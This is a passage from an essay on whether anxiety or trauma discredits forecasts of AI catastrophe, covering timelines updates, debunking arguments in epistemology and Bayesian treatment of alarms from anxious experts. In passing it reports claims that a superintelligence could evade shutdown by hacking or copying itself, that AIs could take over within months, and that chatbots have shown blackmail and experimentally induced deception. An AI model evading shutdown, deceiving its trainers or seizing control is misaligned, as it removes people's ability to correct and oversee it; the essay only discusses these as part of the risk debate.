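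Many commenters thought the date was a poor choice. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that most people he knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period. He thought it would make no sense to treat a calm 2028 as a turning point under about 80% of the predictions people had registered. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, said in the comments that he now put the chance at 50% by the end of 2028. Another commenter raised the more basic objection that if little has changed by 2028, that is evidence that superintelligence will come later, but very little evidence of how dangerous it will be.

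The test is weak in one direction, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose the chance of dramatic change by January 2028 was 20% if the 2025 forecasts came from a sober reading of the evidence, and 5% if fear had inflated them. No dramatic change by then would have a probability of 80% on the first view and 95% on the second, which favours the second by about 1.2 to 1. Dramatic change would favour the first by 4 to 1.

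Thirteen months before the date, dramatic change looks more likely than it did when Valentine wrote. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead, Kokotajlo and their colleagues all said they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than do without it. Previously, the most bullish of them had given even odds of such an AI before 2029. They changed their minds because METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. If so, the speed-up is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

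The estimate is uncertain. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, states that a combined score on many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under different assumptions about how hard the tests were, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also concluded that growth in computing power couldn't explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026) records that Paul Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months, but it also has a section on the many sceptics.

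So January 2028 will probably not feel like mid-2025, but this doesn't contradict Valentine, who expected the situation to look ever more dire. He wanted to know whether that would be because it was getting worse or because frightened people always see it getting worse. The alarm of November 2026 fits both explanations. When Kokotajlo shared the new forecast, he wrote that he felt fear, sadness and anger, which either trauma or bad news could cause.

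Measured progress is more informative than the forecasters' mood. Valentine thought that if distress was driving the forecasts, people would keep finding that AI was taking a little longer than expected. This happened to some extent at first. Kokotajlo's timelines had lengthened by about a year when he commented on the post, and he said that this had been really nice, psychologically. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%.

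Then the forecasts began to move the other way. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) hardly changed their dates in August, and the large revision came in November, after METR's report. Forecasters outside this circle had mostly made the opposite error and expected too little progress. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found this error among the general public, AI experts and forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly expected too much, and only slightly.

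This counts against the simplest version of Valentine's theory, at least for the AI Futures Project. If fear alone had set its dates, they would probably not have moved further into the future in 2025, or stayed almost the same in August 2026. Valentine could answer that he is more interested in why frightening forecasts spread than in why people make them. AI 2027 did reach far more people than forecasts with later dates, and its accuracy doesn't explain that, since nobody could check the forecast when it went viral.

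Neither outcome in 2028 would distinguish a real danger from an exaggerated fear. If the superhuman researcher arrives in 2027, the people who predicted it will have been right about speed but could still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone. If it doesn't arrive, they will have been wrong, but forecasters make mistakes for many reasons, and one commenter saw no reason to single out trauma. A catastrophe would prove the danger real, but some people might still have been more afraid than the evidence justified, as with the burning building. Valentine acknowledged in the comments that the test was messier than he had hoped.

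Other readers suggested tests that could be run right away. One proposed comparing how much attention people give to a topic with how much it matters. This commenter thought the arrival date of powerful AI was more gripping than it was important for planning, while research into the inner workings of AI models was important but not very gripping. People who talk constantly about dates and rarely about the research would fit Valentine's description. The commenter guessed that most people involved in AI safety fit it, but that a substantial minority did not. Another reader suggested giving people a standard mood questionnaire and seeing whether those who take up exercise or meditation become less worried about AI as well as happier. These tests wouldn't show how dangerous AI is, but they could show whether distress affects people's estimates, which is what Valentine's theory is about.

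### When nobody can yet show who is wrong

Lewis chose examples that anyone can check in a few minutes, such as a sum or the sides of a triangle. Nobody can check that quickly whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and by the time we know, it may be too late to act on the answer. If we must show that people are wrong before asking why they believe what they do, we can never ask while it would still help. We don't follow that rule with the deluded friend in Boudry's example, since few of us would inspect his phone line before doubting him.

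A defender of Lewis can reply that the rule asks for less than this. Lewis tells critics to find out which systems of thought "break down as arguments", and people can often do that long before they know whether the conclusion is true. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), did this for three arguments popular with critics of doomers. They rewrote each one as premises and a conclusion, then examined the premises. They say it hardly matters who made the arguments, and they name people only as examples.

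One of the three arguments starts from the premise that AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human failings such as carelessness, bias or malice. If so, we can reduce the risk by reducing those failings, which we have good reason to do anyway, and there is little need to spend much on studying scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over. Swoboda and colleagues object mainly to the last step, because we could do both and may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most. They also doubt the premise, since separate groups of researchers might each act sensibly and still create a danger together. A defender could call that a human failing too, but in that sense every accident with any technology comes from human failings, and the premise is uninformative.

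The second argument is that humanity will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. We could decide not to build it, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could get around the later safeguards, for example by hacking or by copying itself. Not building it would work only if people recognised the danger in time and cooperated, and no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. The third argument is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that it has.

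The paper concludes that all three arguments fall short, a conclusion it could reach without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. But this leaves the size of the risk open, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Some of the paper's replies also rest on judgements that nobody can yet test. Its reply about switching the AI off assumes a machine that outthinks people in nearly every field and makes backups before anyone can turn it off. Readers who doubt that such a machine is possible, or that it would behave this way, will not find the reply convincing. Checking an argument step by step often ends at a premise like this, which some people find obvious and others fanciful.

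Doomers' arguments rest on many such premises, and some critics say this makes them impossible to test. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, make this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They begin by noting that their critics think their work will destroy the world. They say the book relies on parables and an analogy with evolution, and makes no predictions about present-day AI that could turn out false. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a chatbot's good behaviour as weak evidence, since its makers trained it to seem friendly, but they treat bad behaviour as a sign of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues call this way of arguing closer to theology than to science, and compare it to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office plans to poison everyone, when no amount of kindness could clear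 her.

The complaint has some force. If a theory fits whatever happens, then nothing that happens supports it, and anyone very confident in it must have some other source of confidence. But Barnett and colleagues treat parts of the book as testable. They argue that bad behaviour by chatbots, such as blackmail or antisemitism, looks human rather than alien, and so counts against the theory. They also dispute the analogy with evolution. Natural selection, they say, can act only on genes, which hold none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, while training adjusts every connection in an AI directly, so its results should be easier to predict. Whether or not these objections succeed, they are aimed at particular steps in the argument, as Lewis asked.

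Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared, replied that logical arguments are evidence too. An AI might have to be very capable before it could deceive its trainers, so the absence of deception in weaker systems may not be reassuring. One reader added that when researchers do produce deception in experiments, people dismiss the experiments as artificial. This is a fair defence of worrying before the evidence is in, but a weaker one of an estimate above 95%, because without tests critics can't refute the theory and supporters can't confirm it.

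Without identifying a bad premise in either, a bulverist could dismiss Swoboda and colleagues' paper because one of its authors works for the Future of Life Institute, and Barnett and colleagues' essay because its authors run an AI company.

Lewis's rule needs a small change for questions that nobody can settle in time. A critic who can't show that an estimate is false can still try to show that it is higher or lower than the person's own arguments support. Suppose a doomer's argument has four steps, all of which must hold for a catastrophe to happen, and he gives each an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones do. His argument supports an estimate of about 41% (0.8⁴). If he says 95%, the critic should first ask whether he has other arguments, because several separate routes to catastrophe could add up to a higher figure. If he has none, his reasons don't explain the gap between 41% and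 95%, and it is fair to ask whether fear does. Valentine offered fear as an explanation without first checking for such a gap.

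## Debunking arguments: when a cause gives reason for doubt

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief deserves less trust because what produced it does not respond to the truth. Someone can make this argument without claiming or assuming that the belief is false, and so can avoid both the genetic fallacy and bulverism. Many psychological explanations of doomers and optimists would be more reasonable as debunking arguments.

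Debunking arguments are at least as old as Plato's *Republic*, in which Glaucon tries to undermine Socrates' claim that justice is valuable in itself. Glaucon says that weak people lost more by suffering injustice than they could gain by committing it, so they agreed on laws and called them just. Egeland (2022) opens *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* with this example and finds that such arguments usually combine a premise about how somebody came to hold a belief with a premise about why a belief formed that way isn't justified.

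Suppose a researcher who has been anxious all her life puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 40%. A critic could argue as follows:

1. Her anxious disposition influenced her estimate.
2. That influence does not respond to whether AI is dangerous.
3. Nothing independent of that influence supports her estimate.
4. Therefore, her estimate deserves less trust.

A doomer could make the same argument about a colleague who has always been cheerful and puts the chance at 1%:

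1. His cheerful disposition influenced his estimate.
2. That influence does not respond to whether AI is safe.
3. Nothing independent of that influence supports his estimate.
4. Therefore, his estimate deserves less trust.

Both arguments have the same form, but one could succeed and the other fail, because there might be good evidence about her anxiety and none about his cheerfulness. The low estimate needs support as much as the high one does. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% is 99% confident that it won't happen, and a cheerful disposition supports that confidence no better than an anxious one supports an estimate of 40%.

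### Did the disposition influence the estimate?

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, defines an irrelevant influence on a belief as a factor that influenced the belief but does not bear on whether it is true. The same factor can be irrelevant to one belief and relevant to another. Being born in San Francisco may have shaped Elise's views on gay rights without being evidence for them, but it is clearly relevant to a friend's belief about where she was born.

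To know whether anxiety influenced the researcher's estimate, we would have to know what she would have said if she were calmer, which nobody can observe. Even if a study showed that anxious people give higher estimates on average, anxiety could have lowered hers. Vavova mentions that a staunch atheist may owe his atheism to very religious parents. Similarly, a researcher who knows that she worries too much might halve the first number that comes to mind and end up with an estimate that is too low.

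An influence can also be real but harmless. A woman who took up astronomy to impress a boyfriend may still know how far away the moon is. Vavova therefore asks separately which influences are irrelevant and which are a problem. Irrelevant factors influence nearly everything we believe, so if they were always a problem, we would have to give up nearly all our beliefs. The researcher's anxiety would also be harmless if all it did was lead her to read about AI.

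### Does the influence respond to the danger?

A disposition that someone has had since childhood can't depend on how dangerous AI is, but it is only part of what produced the estimate. An over-sensitive smoke alarm goes off when someone burns the toast, but it also goes off when there is a fire, so its owner shouldn't ignore it. If a wiring fault makes the alarm sound all day, he can learn nothing from it. The critic has to show that the researcher's judgement is like the faulty alarm, and that she would have said 40% whatever she had read.

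White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, discusses a similar example, a fuel gauge. A driver who sees the gauge read full has reason to think the tank is full. If he then learns that the needle is stuck, he loses that reason, because the gauge would have read full even if the tank had been empty. The example may seem to support a general test, that a belief is unjustified if you would have held it even if it were false.

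White argues that this test is too strong. Suppose a jury concludes from fingerprints, eyewitnesses and matching DNA that the defendant is guilty. If an elaborate conspiracy had faked all this evidence, the jurors would have seen the same evidence and still believed that nobody had framed him. That belief therefore fails the test. But if it isn't justified, their belief that he is guilty can't be justified either, and then hardly any jury could ever convict.

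The test is even less suitable for probabilities. When a good weather forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain, about 60% of those days turn out dry. So the anxious researcher could reasonably have said 40% even if no catastrophe were coming. Her estimate is open to criticism if different evidence would not have changed it, for instance experiments showing that a method of controlling AI works. If she has lowered her estimate after good news in the past, the critic's second premise is probably false.

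Egeland discusses another test, proposed by the philosopher Richard Joyce. Joyce holds that a belief loses its justification if we can completely explain why someone holds it without assuming that it is true. But this test would make beliefs about the future unjustified. A man's intentions may completely explain his belief that he will go to work at eight tomorrow. A train strike might stop him, but his belief today is still justified. Likewise, no estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe, high or low, can be caused by the catastrophe itself, which hasn't happened, so Joyce's test would make all such estimates unjustified.

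Showing that someone could easily have believed something else is also not enough to cast doubt on their belief. In Egeland's example, a girl asks her mother where babies come from. The mother had planned to say that storks bring them, but to her own surprise she tells the truth. The girl's true belief is justified, even though she could easily have been told something false. A doomer who would have become an optimist if she had answered a different job advertisement may be in the same position. Egeland concludes that no single test separates good debunking arguments from bad ones, and that whether each one works depends on the details of its causal story.

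### Does anything else support the estimate?

Critics often leave out the premise that nothing independent supports the estimate, perhaps because it is so hard to establish. Egeland helps to show what establishing it would take by distinguishing the reason that moves someone to believe something from a reason that counts in favour of believing it. The researcher may base her 40% estimate only on the dread she feels when she thinks about superintelligence, which is not a good reason for it. Or she may base it on arguments that are good reasons, but learn something that defeats them, such as that her anxiety makes her misjudge arguments of this kind.

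White similarly distinguishes blocking from undermining debunkers. A blocking debunker prevents a belief from being justified, whether or not the believer knows about the debunker. Dread would be a blocking debunker if it were the researcher's only basis for her estimate. An undermining debunker removes justification that she had before she learnt about the debunker.

Both kinds concern the belief as she actually holds it. It is harder to show that she has no justification available for it, because, as Egeland points out, the critic would have to examine all her reasons, including those that didn't lead her to the belief. In the case of AI, that means examining the arguments about AI, which people who offer psychological explanations are often trying to avoid.

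Whether an estimate has independent support also depends on who is relying on it. White thinks we rely on other people's beliefs much as we rely on a gauge. If a friend who has just looked in the tank believes that it is full, her belief is evidence for us, and we lose that evidence if we learn that she would have believed this whether or not it was full. But we don't normally treat our own beliefs as evidence in this way. A driver who believes his tank is full has reasons, such as having just filled it, and those reasons remain when he learns something unflattering about his psychology.

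A stranger who has heard only the researcher's estimate is relying on her judgment. The researcher also has her arguments, and can reply that they are as good as they were before anyone mentioned her anxiety. But her anxiety may also have affected how she judged them.

### Oxford and Harvard

The philosopher G. A. Cohen worried about the cause of one of his beliefs even though he had reasons for it. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those from Harvard tended to reject it. The distinction is between statements that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements whose truth also depends on the world, such as "most bachelors rent". Both groups knew the same arguments.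 Cohen realised that he would probably have rejected the distinction if he had gone to Harvard. This disturbed him, because having studied at Oxford is no reason to accept it.

Many people who work on AI could tell a similar story. Suppose a student chooses one of two research groups because it is nearer the sea. Both groups read the same papers, but nearly everyone in her group puts the chance of catastrophe above 30%, while nearly everyone in the other puts it below 2%. Three years later, she puts the chance at 35%.

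White argues that disagreement is the only reason for Cohen to worry. According to Vavova, White considers a variant in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that if it had any, they would reject the distinction. White agrees that Cohen should still worry. His explanation is roughly that clever, well-informed Harvard professors reject the distinction and would persuade their students to reject it too, so Cohen's reason to worry is still that able people disagree with him.

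If White is right, psychological explanations add little to the debate about AI. Everybody already knows that able people disagree about the risk, and learning that some of them are anxious would give no further reason for doubt.

Vavova replies that we can have reason to distrust a belief even if nobody disagrees with it. If a dictator had brainwashed the whole population, their agreement with him would not be reassuring. She also points out that disagreement and irrelevant influences often suggest different kinds of error. When two people get different answers to a sum, one of them has probably made a one-off slip. Evidence of bias or indoctrination suggests an error that will recur in every judgement of the same kind.

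Vavova seems to be right that a belief's cause can give reason for doubt even when nobody disagrees. If the whole world expected a robot takeover because of a century of films, that expectation would still be suspect. But White's argument does explain much of what happens in practice. When someone says "you only think that because of the people you work with", the remark is often uncomfortable just because it reminds us that other people, who are no less clever, think something else.

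### Evidence of error

Some philosophers deny that the cause of a belief can ever be a reason to revise it. Ronald Dworkin thought that if your upbringing inclined you towards a belief that your evidence supports, you could count yourself lucky. Vavova replies that if you learn that someone hypnotised you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should become less confident that it is, just as you should if you look in an atlas and find that the capital is Augusta. Learning about the hypnosis gives you evidence that you may have made a mistake, even though it gives you no evidence about Maine.

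She develops this with an imaginary experiment. You watch a short video and then read some data about whether pets help chronically ill old people. The data convince you, and you buy your grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters write to say that for half the participants, the video contained hidden images that primed all of them to find the data compelling. They can't tell you which half you were in.

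You can't reasonably answer that because pets do help and you believe they do, you were lucky enough to see the ordinary video. But one of the experimenters, who also finds the data convincing, may dismiss the idea that hidden images have influenced her. For her this is a mere possibility, like having been adopted, whereas you have learnt that there was a 50% chance that hidden images influenced you.

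Under Vavova's Good Independent Reason Principle, you must revise your confidence in a claim, if you can, to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the claim itself or on your arguments and evidence for it. Being mistaken includes being irrational, unreliable or overconfident, as well as having a false belief.

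Whether Cohen should worry depends on what he knew about the two universities. He thought they trained philosophers equally well, and if there is a fact of the matter about the distinction, one group of students must be wrong. Apart from his own view of the distinction, he had no reason to think that the error was at Harvard, so he should have become less confident. He would have had such a reason if he had known that the distinction's leading opponent at Harvard was a spellbinding teacher and its leading defender at Oxford a dull one. Harvard students would then have been more likely to adopt a teacher's opinion uncritically, and Cohen could have said so without assuming that his own opinion was correct.

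The student who wanted to live by the sea can ask herself the same question. If she has no reason to think that her group judges risks better, other than that she agrees with its conclusions, she should be less sure of her 35%. If she knows that members of the other group lose their funding when they talk about catastrophe, and that nobody in her own group faces such pressure, she has an independent reason to trust her colleagues more.

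Permissivists think that the same evidence can make more than one conclusion rational. This is plausible for AI, where estimates of 10% and 20% might both be reasonable. But most permissivists also think that people can violate their own standards, and Vavova points out that an irrelevant influence can also be evidence that someone has done so. If the researcher normally dismisses arguments that rest on a single analogy, but accepts one when it frightens her, she has violated her own standards, even if somebody else could reasonably estimate 40%.

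Under Vavova's principle, people have to revise a belief only when they have positive reason to suspect an error. They don't have to prove that they are reliable before believing anything. White worried that a demand for independent support would lead to general scepticism, since nobody can show that he isn't a brain in a vat without using the beliefs in question, and Vavova agrees that such a demand would go too far. Telling a doomer "perhaps you're just anxious" doesn't yet give her reason to suspect an error, but evidence that she is anxious, and that anxiety distorts judgements of this kind, would.

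### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

Philosophers often discuss this problem using the example of a pilot with hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs a person's judgement while leaving her feeling clear-headed. In the version in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* (Schoenfield 2025), a cargo pilot is flying from London to Philadelphia when her employer asks whether she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. At first she thinks the chance is 50%. She then reads her dials, does the calculation and becomes confident that she has enough. Ground control warns her that she has had hypoxia for several minutes, and that pilots in this state do no better than chance at such calculations. Ground control is mistaken and her calculation is correct, but she has no way of knowing this. Many philosophers think she should go back to 50%.

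Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, uses the pilot example to defend an independence requirement. When someone has reason to doubt a piece of her own thinking, she must judge how reliable it is without relying on it. He gives the example of a junior doctor who has been awake for 27 hours and calculates a drug dose. Even if the dose is right, it would be irrational for the doctor to reason that the patient's chart supports it and that tiredness therefore can't have affected him.

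The anxious researcher would make the corresponding mistake if she said that her arguments show that AI is very dangerous, so her anxiety must have helped her see a real danger. Her cheerful colleague would make it if he said that AI is obviously safe, so his good mood can't have misled him.

The requirement still lets her use many facts about her reasoning, as long as she doesn't assume that it is correct. In another of Christensen's examples, you do a simple addition several times, on paper and with a calculator, and get 17. A friend who has apparently been just as careful says she got 13. You needn't become much less confident, because two clear-headed people are very unlikely to get different answers after so much checking. You know that you were clear-headed and sincere, so your friend is probably joking or unwell. You could have reasoned this way before you saw the sum. Similarly, the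 researcher may point out that she wrote down her argument step by step, that several sceptics looked for errors in it, or that her worries about other subjects have usually turned out to be about right.

If these facts suggest that she is reliable, she may go back to relying on her arguments and use them to explain where the optimists go wrong. If they suggest that she isn't, rereading her arguments will not help much. Christensen notes that the pilot's warning applies to any calculation she might do from the dials, including one she hasn't started. An anxious person will still be anxious when she rereads the arguments, so it would be better to ask someone else to check them.

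The analogy with the pilot is imperfect because the example stipulates exactly how bad her thinking is. Nobody has shown that anxious people do no better than chance when they judge arguments about AI. Without a figure like ground control's, the researcher has reason to be cautious, but not to ignore everything she has worked out.

### Do good reasons stand whatever their cause?

Opponents of this view think the pilot should stay confident because her dials showed enough fuel and she read them correctly. Facts about her brain have no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. These philosophers hold that first-order reasons support a conclusion equally well whatever caused someone to accept them, and that a person who has reasoned well may go on believing her conclusion. Schoenfield lists White and Srinivasan among the philosophers who argue against lowering one's confidence in such cases.

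Christensen compares two exams to show what is wrong with this. The first is multiple-choice, with the correct answers spread at random over the letters A to E, so before you read question 8 you give answer C a 20% chance. You then see that the question is 2.5 × (9 − 3) and answer C is 15, and you become almost certain that C is right. In the second exam, you do the same calculation and write down 15. Then you learn that somebody gave you a drug that makes people get four out of five such problems wrong while they feel perfectly lucid. Your confidence in 15 should fall to about 20%.

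In both exams you have a statistic that points to 20% and a question whose only correct answer is 15. The calculation outweighs the statistic in the first exam but not in the second. If good reasons kept their full force whatever you learnt about yourself, the calculation should outweigh the statistic in both. The independence requirement explains the difference, because the drug in the second exam gives you a reason to doubt the calculation itself.

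The opponents have a better argument from probability theory. Bayesians, who treat rational beliefs as probabilities that change with evidence, usually say that you should respond to evidence as you would have planned to beforehand. Before take-off, the pilot can ask what a certain set of readings would show about her fuel, and the answer doesn't depend on her future oxygen supply. So by her own estimate, the most accurate plan is to draw the correct conclusion from the readings and ignore any warning about hypoxia. Yet in the air it seems reckless to ignore the warning.

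Schoenfield considers whether the pilot could avoid the conflict by treating her own reasoning as an instrument. When we learn that an instrument is no better than chance, we undo whatever change in belief we based on it, and Bayesians have no difficulty with that. But if the pilot's reasoning is an instrument for finding out what the readings support, she should have no opinion until she has used it. Then the readings by themselves support neither answer, so there is nothing for the instrument to find out.

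Schoenfield sketches a tentative solution that distinguishes the pilot's immediate confidence from her confidence after reflection. If someone asked the pilot before take-off what a set of readings would show, she would have no idea after five seconds, but with plenty of time she would form a definite opinion. In her immediate judgments, she defers to her reflective opinion as she would to an expert's, until she hears that she has hypoxia. This solution abandons the usual idea that the pilot is uncertain about what is rational.

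If something like this is correct, our own beliefs are more like gauges than White allowed. Nobody can see at a glance what several hundred pages about AI imply. The researcher worked it out over months, and when she now says 40%, she is partly trusting earlier reasoning that she can't repeat on the spot.

The opposing view is still right that an argument can be assessed without considering the psychology of the person who makes it. If the pilot radios her readings to an engineer on the ground, he can calculate whether she has enough fuel, and her hypoxia doesn't affect his answer. Readers who can follow the researcher's argument can likewise check it themselves.

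Christensen admits that nobody has yet stated the independence requirement precisely. The tired doctor fairly clearly has to set aside his reasoning from the chart to the dose. On large questions, such as those in economics or philosophy, it is much harder to say which evidence to set aside, because so many beliefs bear on one another. AI catastrophe is a question of this kind. A doomer's opinions about evolution, politics and how companies behave may all be among her reasons for 40%, and if she sets them all aside, she may have little left to judge herself by. Christensen is inclined to think that one should set aside all the direct support for the disputed claim, but he isn't confident about it.

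### When to investigate

Many cases fall between the hypnotist's victim, who should give up her belief, and the woman who took up astronomy for her boyfriend, who needn't worry about hers. Consider an engineer whose father died in an accident at a factory that the owners had called safe. She distrusts AI companies when they say that their systems are under control, and she wonders whether this is because of her father. She has some reason to suspect a bias, but not enough to give up her opinion, so she should look into it.

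She could try to find out how strong the influence is, for instance by judging safety claims from another industry and comparing her judgements with its accident record. If that isn't possible, she could look for further evidence about AI that doesn't depend on whether she trusts the companies. Or she could show her evidence to someone with no such history. If that person reaches a similar conclusion, this suggests that the evidence supports it, though her father's death may still have affected her. If she has no time for any of this, she isn't irrational to keep her opinion in the meantime.

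Most psychological explanations of views on AI seem to identify an influence that could have distorted someone's estimate, without showing that it did or by how much.

### What should replace 40%?

If a debunking argument succeeds completely, someone who believed in ghosts because of a Ouija board can suspend judgement about whether they exist. It is less clear what the researcher should do with her 40%. She can't replace it with 0%, because that is the most confident opinion an optimist could have.

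A 50% estimate also expresses an opinion, because it depends on how the possible outcomes are divided. Splitting the probability equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe gives 50%, but splitting it equally among, say, catastrophe, great prosperity and muddling through gives catastrophe only a third.

In Schoenfield's examples there is always a number to go back to. Suppose you start with probability p that there is enough fuel, and an instrument that is right with probability r indicates that there is. By Bayes' theorem, your new probability should be

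pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

If p is 50% and the instrument is right 90% of the time, you should move to 90%. If you then learn that it is right only half the time, r is 0.5 and the formula reduces to p, so you go back to 50%. If you had started at 80%, you would go back to 80%.

The pilot already knew where she had been when she looked at the dials. The researcher probably had no opinion about AI catastrophe before she began to read about it, and if she had one, she was already anxious when she formed it, so she probably has no earlier estimate free of that influence to return to. A stranger who relied on her estimate can go back to his own earlier one, but its cause could be questioned too. He could adopt the median of 5% from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but he would need a reason to think that their estimates are more reliable than hers.

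The argument doesn't show whether the researcher should lower her estimate. Vavova says that how far and in which direction people should revise depends on the case, and that they generally can't correct for an influence unless they know how it affected them. If anxiety raised the researcher's estimate from 25% to 40%, she should return to 25%, but if she had overcorrected for her anxiety, she should raise her estimate. If she knows only that something has distorted her judgement, she may have no better number than 40%, but she should change it more readily when new evidence arrives.

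An official might plan to spend money on AI safety because the researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 40%, then cancel the plan when he hears about her anxiety. Doing nothing would be reasonable if the chance were one in a million, but reckless if it were 10%. By cancelling, he acts as if the chance were very small, but her anxiety is no evidence of that.

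## How far a disposition should discount an estimate

The official who cancelled his spending plan must have had some opinion about AI, however vague, before he heard the researcher's estimate. Bayes' theorem shows how far the news of her anxiety should move him back towards that opinion. The calculation treats what she says as a report, like a reading from an instrument. The report's effect depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the danger is real divided by its probability if the danger isn't. As Zenker explains in *Bayesian Argumentation* (2012), a report raises the probability of a claim only if this ratio is greater than 1.

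### An alarm from an anxious expert

The numbers in this example are invented. A listener initially gives a danger a 10% chance of being real. An even-tempered expert sounds the alarm with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it isn't, so her alarm has a likelihood ratio of 4. Out of a thousand such dangers, a hundred would be real. She would sound the alarm for 80 of those and for 180 of the other 900. Since 80 of her 260 alarms would be correct, the listener should raise the estimate from 10% to about 31% on hearing one.

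An anxious expert sounds the alarm with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it isn't, a ratio of 1.5. She catches 90 of the real dangers, ten more than her colleague, but she also raises 540 false alarms, so her alarm should raise the listener's estimate only from 10% to about 14%. If a third expert sounds the alarm whether or not the danger is real, her ratio is 1 and the listener's estimate should stay at 10%.

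Suppose the listener took the anxious expert for even-tempered and raised his estimate to 31%. When he learns about her anxiety, he should lower it to 14%, and if he learns that she always sounds the alarm, he should lower it to 10%, where he started. He would have reason to go below 10% only if she were more likely to sound the alarm when there is no danger than when there is.

In *Bad logic, but good statistics* (2011), the statistician John D. Cook calls ad hominem arguments bad logic but good Bayesian statistics, because a statement from an unreliable source is more likely to be false. That is true compared with the same statement from a reliable source, but a claim doesn't necessarily become less likely than it was before when an unreliable source makes it.

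The exception is an anti-reliable source, such as a liar. Oaksford and Hahn (2013) note in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?* that we take the opposite of what a liar says to be more likely. An anxious expert isn't anti-reliable unless greater danger makes her less anxious.

Usually the listener doesn't know an expert's temperament. If he thinks she is equally likely to be even-tempered or anxious, her alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 and raises his estimate to 19%. A critic who then tells him that she is anxious gives him a reason to lower it to 14%, but learning instead that she is even-tempered would give him a reason to raise it to 31%. So anyone who thinks that temperament matters should be as ready to raise an estimate because of it as to lower one.

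Several weak alarms can also add up. If four anxious experts judge the danger independently and all sound the alarm, their combined ratio is about 5 (1.5⁴) and the listener should move to 36%, further than one even-tempered expert's alarm would justify. But experts who read the same papers and talk to each other are not independent, so their four alarms may provide little more evidence than one.

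### Reassurance

The same calculation works for an expert who says there is nothing to worry about. The even-tempered expert gives this reassurance with probability 0.2 if the danger is real and 0.8 if it isn't, which lowers the probability of danger from 10% to about 2.7%. A cheerful expert gives it with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.9 if it isn't. His reassurance lowers the probability only to about 6.9%, because he would probably have said the same about a real danger.

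| Expert (invented numbers) | Alarm: if real / if not | After an alarm | Reassurance: if real / if not | After reassurance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even-tempered | 0.8 / 0.2 | 31% | 0.2 / 0.8 | 2.7% |
| Anxious | 0.9 / 0.6 | 14% | 0.1 / 0.4 | 2.7% |
| Cheerful | 0.4 / 0.1 | 31% | 0.6 / 0.9 | 6.9% |

Reassurance from the anxious expert is as informative as reassurance from her even-tempered colleague. She gives it less often, but it is just as reliable because she rarely fails to worry about a real danger. An alarm from the cheerful expert is also as informative as one from the even-tempered expert, because the cheerful expert rarely raises false alarms. The match is exact only because of the numbers in the example. With other numbers, a report that goes against someone's temperament could be worth somewhat more or less than the even-tempered expert's.

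It is therefore a mistake to call an anxious expert simply "unreliable", because anxiety weakens her alarm in particular, while unreliability weakens everything she says. Psychologists who study arguments often model an unreliable source as someone who is equally likely to assert a claim whether it is true or false. *Cross-Cultural Differences in Informal Argumentation* (Karaslaan, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2018) uses this model, in which a completely unreliable source leaves the listener's belief unchanged. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the even-tempered expert is unreliable in this sense. Her alarm then raises the listener's estimate from 10% to only 17%, and her reassurance lowers it to only 5.6%. Tiredness or ignorance might weaken an expert's word in both directions like this.

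In the model, doubts about a source also limit how far even a very strong report can move us. Oaksford and Hahn consider a source with a 60% chance of being reliable, and an argument that is conclusive if the source is reliable. A listener who starts at 50% can't go above 80%. The report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4, so a listener who starts at 10% can't go above 31%. To go further, he would need to find another source or look at the argument himself.

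### Correcting a stated probability

Experts often give a numerical estimate, which is more informative than a warning alone. A listener who knew how much anxiety had raised the estimate could work out what the expert would have said without the anxiety.

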